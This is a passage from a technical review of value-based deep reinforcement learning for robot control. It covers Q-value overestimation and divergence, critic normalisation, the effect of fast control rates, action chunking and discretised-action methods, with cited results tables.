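In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found the same loop, which they call self-excitation, in larger networks that learned only from recorded data. In a plain network, raising the value of one input also raised the value of a distant input, by about 4.5 times as much in their illustration. Distant inputs include extreme actions, so the policy drifted to the limits of the action range, where the critic kept updating toward its own rising estimates. Using data from training steps 450 to 500 of one run, they correctly predicted that the network would collapse at step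 605.

Q-value estimates rarely seem to grow without limit when the program keeps collecting new data. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates passed 100 in 61 per cent of runs, and many rose above a million before coming back down, but none grew without limit.

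Estimates passed 100 in 94 per cent of the plain Q-learning runs that bootstrapped after one step, but in 21 per cent of those that added up ten real rewards first. Runs with inflated values usually scored worse. Some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with values around 1,000, which suggests that the inflation had preserved the ranking of actions. These agents chose among a few discrete actions and had no actor, so the rates may not carry over to robots.

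### Extra critics and smoothed targets

Double Q-learning (van Hasselt, 2010) reduces overestimation by using two estimates of the Q-function. It chooses the best action with one estimate and takes that action's value from the other. If their errors are independent, the second estimate doesn't share the error that made the action look best in the first. But the resulting target can be too low. For example, if two actions are worth 10 and 9 and the first estimate picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, the target averages 9.8 instead of the true maximum of 10.

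Double DQN, a later version of double Q-learning, uses the target network as one of the two estimates, which avoids training an extra network. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this barely helped actor-critic methods, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks remain too similar to give independent estimates. Even two separately trained critics share a replay buffer, so their errors are not fully independent. TD3 therefore uses the lower of the two critics' values in its learning target, a method called clipped double Q-learning.

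Taking the lower of the two critics' values also creates a bias. If their errors for an action are independent and uniformly distributed between −*e* and *e*, the minimum is too low by *e*/3 on average, and bootstrapping with a discount factor of 0.99 could increase this to about 33*e*. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because an actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error. But the actor also avoids good actions that the critics underrate, and on some tasks taking the minimum lowers the final score.

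TD3's other fix for the critic, target smoothing, adds random noise to the action used in the target. Suppose the critic has a false peak that extends 0.05 to either side of the actor's choice. TD3's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so only about a fifth of the target actions fall within that peak. But smoothing also lowers the target value at real peaks, by about 1 point out of 10 at the right-hand peak of the steering example.

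Fujimoto and colleagues removed TD3's components one at a time, and also replaced the minimum with ordinary double Q-learning. These are average scores over the last ten evaluations of ten runs:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
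| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

The minimum made a large difference on three robots and none to speak of on HalfCheetah. Smoothing helped most on Hopper.

Engineers can adjust the bias by changing the number of critics. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of *N* estimates for each action, then the highest of those minimums across actions. Increasing *N* therefore moves the bias from too high to too low, and the best *N* depends on the task. Averaging several critics reduces random error without biasing the estimates downward, but it doesn't remove errors that the critics share.

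Each extra critic also uses more memory and computation. Kobayashi notes that robots can carry only limited hardware, and that *K* critics with their own target networks require storing 2*K* networks. Target networks also slow learning, because their values are out of date.

### Limiting how far the critic can move

A distributional critic outputs probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns instead of a single number, and the Q-value is the average of those returns weighted by their probabilities. The Q-value cannot exceed the highest return on the list, so it cannot grow without limit. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) proposed learning the distribution of returns to reduce overestimation.

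*XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why such critics train more stably. An ordinary critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the target, so the training signal at its output grows with the error. If the prediction is 10 and a bad target is 1,010, the signal is 1,000. When a distributional critic is trained with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, the signal never exceeds √2, or about 1.4. However, the list must cover the right range of returns, so XQC rescales rewards during training to keep the returns within it.

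Normalisation limits the critic by rescaling the signals between its layers. In the two-state example, each state has one feature, the number that multiplies *w*, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. If both features become 1, both states have the value *w*, and the update becomes α(γ − 1)*w*, which shrinks *w* at any discount below 1. The two states would then be indistinguishable. A real network has hundreds of features per state, and normalisation fixes only the length of the feature vector, so states can still differ in its direction.

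The same reasoning applies to a single transition in a larger network. Let φ and φ′ be the feature vectors of the current and next state-action pairs. When training adjusts the last layer, the prediction moves in proportion to φ·φ and the target in proportion to γφ·φ′. If the vectors have equal length, φ·φ′ cannot exceed φ·φ, so the target cannot move faster than the prediction.

Updates from many transitions can still combine to make learning unstable. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for networks with layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which subtracts the average of a layer's signals and divides by their spread, separately for each input. They split the instability into a part due to off-policy data and a part due to the network's nonlinearity. With LayerNorm, the nonlinear part vanishes as the network gets wider.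 The off-policy part has an upper limit that does not depend on which policy collected the data, and a small penalty on large weights removes what remains.

"Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning" proves that a sufficiently wide network with LayerNorm and L2 regularisation converges without a target network or replay buffer. The proof assumes bounded weights and a learning rate that shrinks over time. It guarantees only that training settles, so the learned values may still be wrong. In Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make bootstrapped learning diverge, LayerNorm accounted for most of the stability. The paper's algorithm, PQN, matched more complex methods on several games, but it chooses from a finite list of actions.

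Yue and colleagues provide more direct evidence for robots. When they trained SAC without its target network on simulated Hopper and Walker robots, scores stayed near zero. With LayerNorm added to the critic, and still without a target network, SAC did as well as the ordinary version.

Researchers disagree about which kind of normalisation is better. Batch normalisation rescales each signal using its average and spread over a batch of training examples. Palenicek and colleagues compared 12 critic designs on a simulated dog with many joints. They measured the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the training loss. A high ratio makes training harder because no single step size suits every direction. Critics with batch normalisation had much lower condition numbers than those with LayerNorm, and designs with lower numbers tended to score higher, though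 this is a correlation on one task. In Atari games, Gallici and colleagues found that LayerNorm helped and that batch normalisation throughout the network could hurt.

Batch normalisation is also easier to get wrong. The actions in the replay buffer differ from those the actor now proposes, so the prediction and the target can be on different scales. Palenicek and colleagues avoid this by passing both sets of actions through the critic in one combined batch. In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), the wrong setting in just one of the critic's passes significantly worsened learning. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the statistics used in every pass, because knowing only that a method uses batch normalisation is not enough to reproduce it.

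Learning also slows as the weights of a normalised layer grow, because doubling them leaves the layer's output unchanged but halves the relative effect of each training step. XQC prevents this by rescaling the weights to a fixed length after every step. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines this rescaling with batch normalisation, a distributional critic and a final limit on the size of the features. It also makes only two training updates per 1,024 new steps of experience, which reduces how often errors feed back into the targets. On four simulated robot tasks, adding the components one by one lowered the condition number each time and improved performance, although normalising the weights added little.

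The benefit of normalisation may depend on the size of the action space. In *FastDSAC* (2026), removing LayerNorm made training slower or less stable on a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, but had little effect on robots with fewer than 30. Normalisation also does not necessarily make results more consistent. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it reduced the differences between training runs for PPO, but that for SAC they generally stayed the same or grew.

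## Why faster control makes actions harder to tell apart

Critic errors matter only if they are large compared with the differences between actions, and those differences depend on how often the robot acts. Suppose a wrong action lowers the return by one unit for every second the robot holds it. A robot that decides 10 times a second holds it for a tenth of a second, so the true Q-values of the right and wrong actions differ by 0.1. At ANYmal's 50 decisions a second, they differ by only 0.02. The value of the state does not shrink, so if it is 50, the critic has to distinguish 50 from 49.98, and an error of 0.1 can easily reverse the ranking.

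A single wrong choice at this speed does little harm, because the robot can correct it 0.02 seconds later. But the state has hardly changed by then, so a critic that ranked the actions wrongly will probably make the same mistake again. A robot that keeps choosing the wrong action loses the full unit every second.

### Why the Q-function collapses

Baird described this problem in 1994, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved it. Let *dt* be the time step, *r* the reward per second and γ the discount per second. The value *V*(*s*) is the return to expect from state *s* when the robot follows its policy. If the robot holds action *a* for one step, it earns *r*(*s*, *a*)*dt* and the state moves by *F*(*s*, *a*)*dt*, where *F* describes the physics. The Bellman equation then gives

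$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,dt + \gamma^{dt}\, V\big(s + F(s,a)\,dt\big)$$

For a small step, the value of the new state is roughly *V*(*s*) plus the slope of *V* times the distance moved, and γ^*dt* is roughly 1 + *dt* ln γ. Multiplying out and dropping terms in *dt*² leaves

$$Q(s,a) \approx V(s) + dt\,\big[\, r(s,a) + \nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a) + \ln\gamma\, V(s) \,\big]$$

The action appears only in the bracketed terms, which are all multiplied by *dt*. As the time step *dt* shrinks, the Q-values of all actions approach *V*(*s*), and in the limit the Q-function no longer ranks actions.

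The proof assumes that *V* is smooth, but *V* is not smooth everywhere. A pendulum with a weak motor can swing straight up from some states, but from others it must first swing back to gain speed. At the boundary between these two sets of states, even a very short action can make a large difference.

Using an actor does not solve the problem, because the actor follows the critic's slope, which shrinks along with the gap. In the steering example, a critic error with a slope of 2 moved the actor from 0.6 to 0.64. If the car decided five times as often, each command would have a fifth of the effect on the return, and the right-hand peak would flatten from 10 − 25(*a* − 0.6)² to 10 − 5(*a* − 0.6)². The same error would then move the actor to 0.8.

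Randomness in the environment makes the problem worse. Nguyen (2026) points out in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* that the useful signal in training shrinks in proportion to the time step, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of the time step. Going from 10 to 50 decisions a second divides the signal by 5 but the noise by only about 2.2, so averaging out the noise takes about five times as many samples. The robot also collects samples five times as fast, so it may not need more time to collect data, but it does need more training.

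Distributional critics have the same weakness. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) proved that the return distributions of different actions converge as the time step shrinks. The distributions converge more slowly, with the square root of the step, but their averages, which normally decide which action to take, still converge at the faster rate.

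### Short sight and weak exploration

Changing the time step also changes how much time the discount covers. A discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at 10 decisions a second but only 2 seconds at 50. An engineer who speeds up the controller and keeps the default discount therefore gets a more short-sighted robot.

At 50 decisions a second, looking 10 seconds ahead means looking 500 steps ahead, so the discount factor has to rise from 0.99 to about 1 − 1/500 = 0.998. At that discount, a constant overestimate at each step builds up to about 500 times its size, compared with 99 times before.

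Standard guarantees also get weaker as the time step shrinks, because a task of fixed duration then contains more decisions. In *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026) prove a bound on the total return that a value-based learner loses while it learns. Their bound does not worsen with smaller steps, but it requires stable dynamics and a sufficiently smooth value function and critic.

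Independent random exploration also becomes less effective as control gets faster. Suppose a robot chooses a random speed for a joint at every step, with a standard deviation of 1 radian per second. After one second, the joint has typically moved about 18 degrees from its starting angle at 10 decisions a second, 8 degrees at 50 and less than 2 degrees at 1,000. The random commands cancel out, so the robot shakes in place and reaches few new positions. Tallec and colleagues proved that as the time between decisions approaches zero, a policy that sometimes replaces its chosen action with a random one follows a completely predictable path.

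Time-correlated noise solves this. DDPG already used one kind, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the noise drifts randomly but is continually pulled back towards zero. With the settings of Tallec and colleagues, a disturbance fades over about 0.13 seconds however often the robot acts, so a random push lasts long enough to move the body.

### Learning the advantage per second

Baird's remedy was to learn the expression in brackets directly. This quantity is the advantage divided by the time step:

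$$A(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{dt}$$

In the opening example, the advantages of the right and wrong actions differ by 1 at any decision rate, so an error of 0.1 in *A* is always a tenth of that gap.

Tallec and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for deep networks called deep advantage updating. One network estimates *V*, another estimates *A*, and *V* + *dt* · *A* has to satisfy the Bellman equation. Training could otherwise shift value from one network to the other without changing the total, so the algorithm subtracts the second network's output for the policy's own action, which fixes that action's advantage at zero.

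The learning rates also have to shrink in proportion to the time step. Tallec and colleagues proved that if they shrink more slowly, the weights can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time, and if they shrink faster, the weights stop moving. But when the dynamics are random, the variance of the rescaled training signal still grows as the time step gets smaller.

Tallec and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with five training runs per setting. Time steps ranged from 0.05 down to 0.002 seconds on two running robots, Ant and Half-Cheetah, from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds on BipedalWalker, and down to 0.0005 seconds on the simpler Pendulum and Cartpole tasks. They compared the method with DDPG, except on Cartpole, where they used DQN because the actions are discrete. The baselines also had a rescaled discount and time-correlated noise, so neither a short time horizon nor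 weak exploration can explain their failures.

DDPG's scores fell as the time step shrank on Ant and Half-Cheetah, and on Pendulum they became more variable during training. Advantage updating performed reasonably at every step size on Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Ant, but the Cartpole results were too noisy to interpret. It did not clearly work on Half-Cheetah, where its performance also seemed to depend on the time step. Tallec and colleagues suggest that the robot can settle into several poor ways of moving, such as sliding on its head or back. The value function may then jump between neighbouring states, which violates the smoothness assumption.

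Tallec and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the experiment. The replay buffer always held one million steps, or almost 14 hours of experience at the longest time step on Ant but only 33 minutes at the shortest. They also left out PPO, noting that on-policy methods might tolerate small time steps with the right settings. The results therefore show that fast control hurts DDPG, but not that it hurts value-based methods more than PPO.

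The theory has since moved beyond deterministic physics. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (Jia and Zhou, 2023) defines a "little q-function", the advantage per second for systems with continuous random disturbances, and shows how to learn it from on-policy or off-policy data. If the value function and the q-function are correct, a certain running total of rewards and values has no predictable drift, so training adjusts both functions until the drift disappears. Jia and Zhou tested their algorithms on two simulated examples.

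Nguyen argues that these conditions are hard to train with neural networks and reports that earlier continuous-time methods still did worse than ordinary ones, even with irregular time steps. Nguyen instead updates the two quantities in turn. The resulting versions of SAC and TD3 outperformed both kinds of method on simulated control tasks.

### Holding an action, or valuing a sequence

A simpler remedy is to decide less often, as the Atari program did by repeating each move for several frames. If a robot running at 50 steps a second holds each action for five steps, the gap in the opening example returns to 0.1 and a discount of 0.99 again gives a horizon of about 10 seconds. Random actions also last longer, so they move the robot further. The drawback is that the command stays constant for a tenth of a second.

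Action chunking avoids this by letting the policy choose a short sequence of different actions. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, applied it to value learning and called the method Q-chunking. The critic rates a whole sequence of *h* actions, and its training target is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{t+h-1} + \gamma^h\, Q(s_{t+h},\, \text{next sequence})$$

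Each Q-chunking update carries value back by *h* steps instead of one. Ordinary multi-step returns do this too, but they credit the first action with rewards that depend on later actions, which an outdated policy may have chosen. Q-chunking avoids this problem because its critic receives all the actions that produced the rewards.

Chunking also reduces the number of bootstrapping steps. At a discount of 0.99, a constant overestimate at each step builds up to 99 times its size with single actions, but to about 19 times with chunks of five. However, a chunk of five actions for a seven-jointed arm has 35 dimensions, so the overestimate at each step may be larger.

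Li, Zhou and Levine trained a simulated robot arm on recorded data for one million steps, then let it practise for another million. To choose a chunk of actions, the program sampled several from a network that imitated the recordings and took the one with the highest Q-value. Across 25 tasks with sparse rewards, Q-chunking succeeded 86 per cent of the time. The matching method without chunks succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and a version with multi-step returns 50 per cent. On the tasks with four cubes, the success rates were 73, 12 and 0 per cent.

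These experiments did not vary the time step, so they do not show that a wider gap between actions caused the improvement. Chunking also changed exploration. Early in training, the gripper moved more steadily and reached more places than it did without chunking, when it often paused. The method depended on the recordings, so it did not work out of the box. When Li and colleagues added chunks to an ordinary algorithm that did not imitate the data, overall success fell from 67 to 61 per cent.

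Chunk length also matters. On the three-cube tasks, chunks of 10 actions worked best. With chunks of 25, learning was faster at first but final performance was lower. With chunks of 50, the agent never succeeded.

Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, let the critic rate long sequences while the policy commits only to a short one. A second critic estimates how good each short sequence would be with the best possible continuation. In simulated tasks learned entirely from recorded data, with settings tuned for each task, the average scores out of 100 were:

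| Task | One-step learning | Multi-step returns | Q-chunking | Long critic, short policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47 | 93 | 20 | 98 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 27 | 35 | 92 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 95 | 48 | 92 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 19 | 93 | 20 | 96 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 19 | 91 | 28 | 83 |

One-step learning did badly throughout. Multi-step returns, which don't use chunks, came close to the new method or beat it on four of the six tasks. Much of the benefit on those four tasks seems to come from carrying value back over many steps, and the decoupled critic seems to add most on the four-cube and eight-cube tasks.

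Chunking can also work without recorded data. *SEAR* (Nagy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) trained its critic on every opening part of a chunk, so a chunk of ten actions supplied ten training targets. During practice, the robot carried out a random number of the planned actions before planning again, which gave the policy experience of deciding in more states. SEAR reached over 80 per cent success on the 20 hardest tasks of Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The best method without chunks reached about 60 per cent, and adding chunks to that method cut its success to around 20. But SEAR's training updates took about twice as long per step, and with the same amount of training computation, the method without chunks did better, reaching 62 per cent to SEAR's 48.

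### The cost of reacting late

A car travelling at 30 metres per second and making 50 decisions a second covers 0.6 metres between decisions. If it commits to a chunk of ten actions at a time, it covers 6 metres before it can respond to anything new. A walking robot that someone pushes at the start of a chunk has to finish the chunk before it can catch itself.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* bounds this loss. Suppose that blindly replaying the best reactive policy's actions changes the probabilities of the resulting states by at most 1 per cent. With chunks of five actions, a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best chunked policy can then lose up to 17 points of return out of a possible 100. This is a worst case, and nothing is lost where the outcome of an action sequence is fully predictable.

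Recorded data can also make a blind sequence look better than it is. For example, human drivers might coast for half a second and then brake whenever the car ahead slows down. This usually ends well in the recordings, so the critic rates the sequence highly. But a car that commits to it in advance will sometimes brake on an empty road, or coast too long behind a car that stops sooner. Even without this problem, chunked learning can fail to combine the best parts of different sequences. In a small grid world, *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that chunked learning settles on values that are too low, while one-step learning is slower but eventually reaches the correct values.

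The best compromise depends on the task. In SEAR's manipulation tasks, policies trained on chunks of ten actions did best when they replanned after four to six. Replanning after every action often made the robot pause, and finishing the whole chunk first made it react too slowly. For locomotion, Nagy and colleagues say current chunking methods do not work, even if the robot uses chunks only during training, because chunking lowers the quality of the data it collects.

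A fixed control rate may be the wrong choice. Nguyen notes that a robot can often move with coarse updates but needs quick corrections when the ground becomes unstable, and that a car needs more frequent decisions near a junction than on an empty road. *TARC* (2025) trains a policy that decides when to issue a new command, with a limit on how often it can do so.

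## Simulation experiments with discretised actions

Several years before Q-chunking, researchers found a way to keep DQN's list of actions short. They cut each joint's range into bins and trained the network to value every joint's bins separately. With *d* joints and *n* bins per joint, the value of a complete action is the mean of *d* separate terms:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} Q_i(s,a_i)$$

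Here *a*ᵢ is the bin that joint *i* uses. Suppose a shoulder's three bins have values 4, 9 and 5, and an elbow's have 6, 2 and 3. The best action combines the 9 and the 6, for a Q-value of 7.5. No other combination scores higher, because each joint's term is independent of the other joint's bin. The program therefore compares six numbers instead of nine combinations, and in general the number of values to compare falls from *n*ᵈ to *d* × *n*. The 17-torque humanoid with 33 bins per torque needs 561 network outputs instead of 6.5 × 10²⁵. The training target uses the mean of the joints' separate maxima.

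Each term still depends on the state of the whole robot, so the elbow's values depend on the shoulder's position but not on the action chosen for the shoulder at the same step.

Finer bins still increase overestimation. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, going from 3 bins to 33 raises one joint's overestimate from 50 to 94 per cent of the largest possible error. The method averages over joints, so the bias does not grow with the number of joints. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) compares several ways of splitting up the Q-function with 11 bins per continuous dimension, and lists greater overestimation as a drawback of the extra bins.

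### Two joints that must match

A sum of separate terms cannot represent that the right choice for one joint depends on the choice for the other. Suppose a robot holds a tray with two arms, and each arm can move up or down. The reward is 1 if both arms move the same way and 0 otherwise.

For the mean to be 1 for both matched pairs, the two "up" terms must add up to 2, and so must the two "down" terms, so all four terms must add up to 4. But both mismatched pairs should be worth 0, which requires the same four terms to add up to 0. If the robot tries all four pairs equally often, the additive function with the smallest squared error gives every pair 0.5. Each arm's two options then have equal estimated values, and if the arms break ties at random, the tray tips half the time. A DQN with one output for each of the four pairs would learn this task easily.

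The result changes if the robot already favours one action. If each arm independently chooses "up" 90 per cent of the time, the best additive fit gives up–up a value of 0.98, the two mismatches 0.18 and down–down −0.62. The last value is badly wrong, but the robot picks a correct action. But it may also settle on the worse action. If the reward for down–down were 2 instead of 1, the fit would still rate it at only −0.43, and the robot would keep choosing up–up. The actor in the steering example got stuck on its lower peak in much the same way.

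*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) tested its additive method, decoupled Q-networks (DecQN), on small games of this kind. In one game, DecQN learned wrong values when it acted entirely at random, but accurate values around the best policy when half its choices were random. In another, which penalised mismatched choices, DecQN could not reliably solve the one-step version when the penalty was high.

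DecQN solved a 1,000-step version of the penalty game in which the two choices were the accelerations of a point mass along two axes. The state included the velocity, which reflected past accelerations along both axes, so the agent could use it to coordinate the two choices. An agent can coordinate a robot's joints in the same way over several time steps, because the robot's body has momentum.

Separate terms also suit the physics of robots, because joint torques enter the equations of motion linearly. Over a short time step, their effect on the value of the next state is therefore roughly a sum with one term per torque. Seyde and colleagues make a similar argument but call its assumptions strong. The argument holds less well, for example, when several joints together determine whether a foot touches the ground. *Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies* (2026), which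 uses the same decomposition, assumes that no constraints link the action dimensions.

### Early tests: branches and sequences

If a method with a few bins per joint matches one with continuous actions, discretisation cannot be the reason value-based learning fails on that task. However, such a comparison does not show that the learned controller would suit a real machine. Most of these tests also used simulated locomotion with a reward at every step.

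Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2018), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a DQN-style network a shared trunk and one output branch per joint. They compared it with a network that had a separate output for every combination of joint actions, on simulated arms that had to reach a target. With three joints, both learned at about the same speed. With five joints and five bins per joint, the second network learned slowly. With nine bins per joint, it had 59,049 actions, and the experiment required too much computation to run.

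Tavakoli and colleagues then compared the branching network with DDPG on four standard robots, with six training runs each. The branching network clearly outperformed DDPG on the 17-torque humanoid, but DDPG did as well or better on the simpler robots. The researchers suggest that DDPG's time-correlated noise helped it explore. The branching network reached similar scores with 17 and 33 bins. Giving each joint a separate network worked badly as the number of joints grew, so the shared trunk seems to let the joints coordinate.

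In *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL*, Metz, Ibarz and colleagues (2017) have the network choose an action for one joint at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. This solves the tray problem. "Up" and "down" are both worth 1 for the first arm, because the second arm can match either. Once the first arm has chosen "up", the second arm's "up" is worth 1 and its "down" is worth 0.

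However, each joint adds another maximum to the chain through which values must pass. This caused large overestimation, so Metz and colleagues trained a second critic that rated complete actions and used it for the bootstrapped targets. In a one-step task with a large lower peak and a smaller higher one, their method found the higher peak and DDPG settled on the lower. They also tuned both methods extensively on five simulated robots, with these average best scores over ten runs:

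| Task (action dimensions) | Sequential prediction | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (2) | 179 | 134 |
| Hopper (3) | 3,343 | 3,296 |
| Half-cheetah (6) | 7,775 | 6,614 |
| Walker2d (6) | 3,228 | 3,641 |
| Humanoid (17) | 3,097 | 3,056 |

The differences on Hopper and Humanoid were tiny. On the half-cheetah, two or four bins were too few, but adding bins beyond that made little difference. The order in which the network chose the joints also mattered little.

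### When full power is enough

Later experiments used even fewer settings. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) allowed each joint only its maximum command in either direction, which engineers call bang-bang control. They replaced the usual bell-shaped action distribution with this two-way choice in four algorithms: PPO, SAC, the off-policy method MPO, and DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment. The restricted versions performed about as well as the originals on most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots.

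The original policies had often drifted to extreme actions anyway. When Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to copy a continuous one, the copies limited to two settings did well on every task except the humanoid. These experiments concern the action space more than value-based learning, since PPO is not value-based and all four algorithms kept an actor.

Optimal control theory explains why extremes often suffice. For a torque *a* between −1 and 1, the part of the return that depends on the current action is roughly

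$$p\,a - c(a)$$

where *p* measures how useful a push is at that moment and *c* is the cost of effort. With no cost, the best torque is always 1 or −1, even if *p* is tiny. The standard example is a minimum-time problem. To cover 100 metres and stop as soon as possible, a car should accelerate fully and then brake fully. Many benchmark tasks resemble this, because they reward speed and charge little or nothing for effort.

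If the cost of torque *a* is |*a*|, the best torque is zero when *p* is between −1 and 1, and full power otherwise. With a quadratic cost, intermediate torques can be best. For example, if *p* = 0.3 and the cost is 0.5*a*², the best torque is 0.3, which gains 0.045. A robot with nine evenly spaced settings can choose 0.25 and gain 0.044. With three settings, its best choice is zero, which gains nothing. With only two, full power in either direction, it loses at least 0.2.

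In 2022, Seyde and colleagues showed that an actor was not needed. Their method, DecQN, chose from three settings per joint (full power one way, off, full power the other way) and used simple random exploration. With one set of hyperparameters and ten runs per task, it was competitive with D4PG and DMPO, two strong actor-critic methods, on robots with up to 38 action dimensions. An ordinary DQN with three settings did about as well on small robots but ran out of memory on larger ones. Methods that searched for the best action by sampling also did worse as the number of dimensions grew.

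Scores dropped when each joint learned from its own target instead of one shared by all the joints, especially on robots with many joints and with 21 bins instead of 3. DecQN was slow to learn the hardest tasks. It trained for 30 million steps to make the humanoid run, or about a week of continuous motion at 50 steps per second. So the size of the action list explains only part of the long training times.

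### Why real motors and passengers may need more

A controller that can only push or pull a joint at full power can approximate gentle control by switching quickly between the two. For example, pushing three-quarters of the time and pulling for the rest produces an average torque of half the maximum, and the robot's mass smooths out the switching. This may be why Seyde and colleagues found that, in simulation, these "bang-bang" policies handled sensor noise, delays and lower control rates about as well as continuous policies did.

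On real hardware, the switching causes problems that the benchmark does not measure. Heat in an electric motor grows with the square of its torque, so this alternation produces four times as much heat as a steady torque of 0.5. Seyde and colleagues warn that the switching can also wear out or damage a robot. A car that switches between accelerating and braking at 3 metres per second squared every tenth of a second keeps an almost constant speed, but each switch jolts its passengers violently.

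An effort penalty, the obvious fix, can stop the robot from exploring. In tasks with sparse rewards and an effort penalty, the continuous policies and those with an "off" setting learned to save effort and never found the reward. The bang-bang policies solved these tasks because they could not save effort.

Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, tried to combine the better exploration of a coarse action grid with the higher final scores of a fine one. Their method, GQN, starts with two bins per joint and adds more, up to nine, when the robot's scores stop improving. On DeepMind Control tasks with effort penalties, GQN achieved higher final scores than a fixed two-bin grid and explored better than a fixed nine-bin grid. Its movements were at least as smooth as D4PG's.

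GQN had more trouble with other kinds of commands. For a simulated arm controlled by velocity, starting with two bins worked badly, probably because the body smooths out velocity commands less than torques. Starting with nine bins and growing to 65 matched D4PG on average. On simulated muscle systems with 39 action dimensions, GQN overestimated Q-values until Seyde and colleagues enlarged the network and cut the discount from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortens the horizon to about 20 steps.

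### Zooming in on an action

Seo, Uruç and James (2024), in *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning*, refine the grid within each decision. Their coarse-to-fine Q-network (CQN) splits each joint's range into a few intervals, picks the one with the highest value and splits that interval again. In the steering example, where the best command was 0.6, three rounds with three intervals each would select the right-hand third of the range, then the interval from 0.56 to 0.78, and finally a command of 0.59. The network compares nine values instead of the 27 needed for a single grid of the same precision.

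After the first round, each joint's values also depend on what the other joints chose in the previous round. This allows some coordination, but later rounds cannot correct an early mistake. If the tray-carrying arms picked opposite halves of their ranges in the first round, they could not come together afterwards.

Seo and colleagues tested CQN on 20 simulated manipulation tasks from RLBench. The robot received only camera images and its own joint positions, and it earned a reward only on success. CQN started with 100 demonstrations per task and trained with both reinforcement learning and imitation. It consistently did better than DrQ-v2, an actor-critic method for camera images, and a version of DrQ-v2 that Seo and colleagues had improved with similar techniques.

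Further experiments varied the design on four of the tasks. With a single round, the success rate rose from 9 per cent with 5 bins to 51 per cent with 65, then fell to 40 per cent with 256. Three rounds of five bins reached 78 per cent. Without the imitation term, success dropped to 2 per cent, and without reinforcement learning it was 37 per cent. Replacing the distributional critic with an ordinary one led to severe overestimation and 17 per cent success. So on these sparse-reward tasks, the method needed demonstrations and a way of controlling value errors as well as a solution to the action-grid problem.

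The same paper includes trials on a real robot arm, which had to put a teddy bear in a drawer, turn a cup upright, press a button and lift the lid off a saucepan. After 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task, CQN learned the tasks within ten minutes of online training. It consistently outperformed the improved DrQ-v2, whose training became unstable in unfamiliar situations. A version that only imitated the demonstrations often failed at steps that needed precision. The success rates are rough because they average only five recent attempts. The demonstrations also set the range of allowed joint movements, so CQN did not work out of the box. A follow-up, *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines the zooming method with sequences of actions.

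### Does it matter which bins the robot adds?

GQN adds bins evenly across the range, which seems wasteful if the robot never uses parts of it. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) adds them only where the Q-values are relatively high. SGQN starts with three bins per joint and can grow to nine. Every 300 episodes, it adds the neighbours of any bin whose average Q-value is above 85 per cent of the best bin's. Every 50 episodes, it may remove bins with low values.

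They tested SGQN on eight DeepMind Control tasks with 2 to 12 action dimensions. Every method trained for one million steps, with a target of seven runs per task. The average final scores for four of the methods were:

| Task (action dimensions) | SGQN | GQN | Bang-bang MPO | DecQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Easy (2) | 962 | 966 | 959 | 182 |
| Reacher Hard (2) | 951 | 953 | 943 | 9 |
| Hopper Hop (4) | 257 | 174 | 203 | 1 |
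| Fish Swim (5) | 715 | 561 | 485 | 80 |
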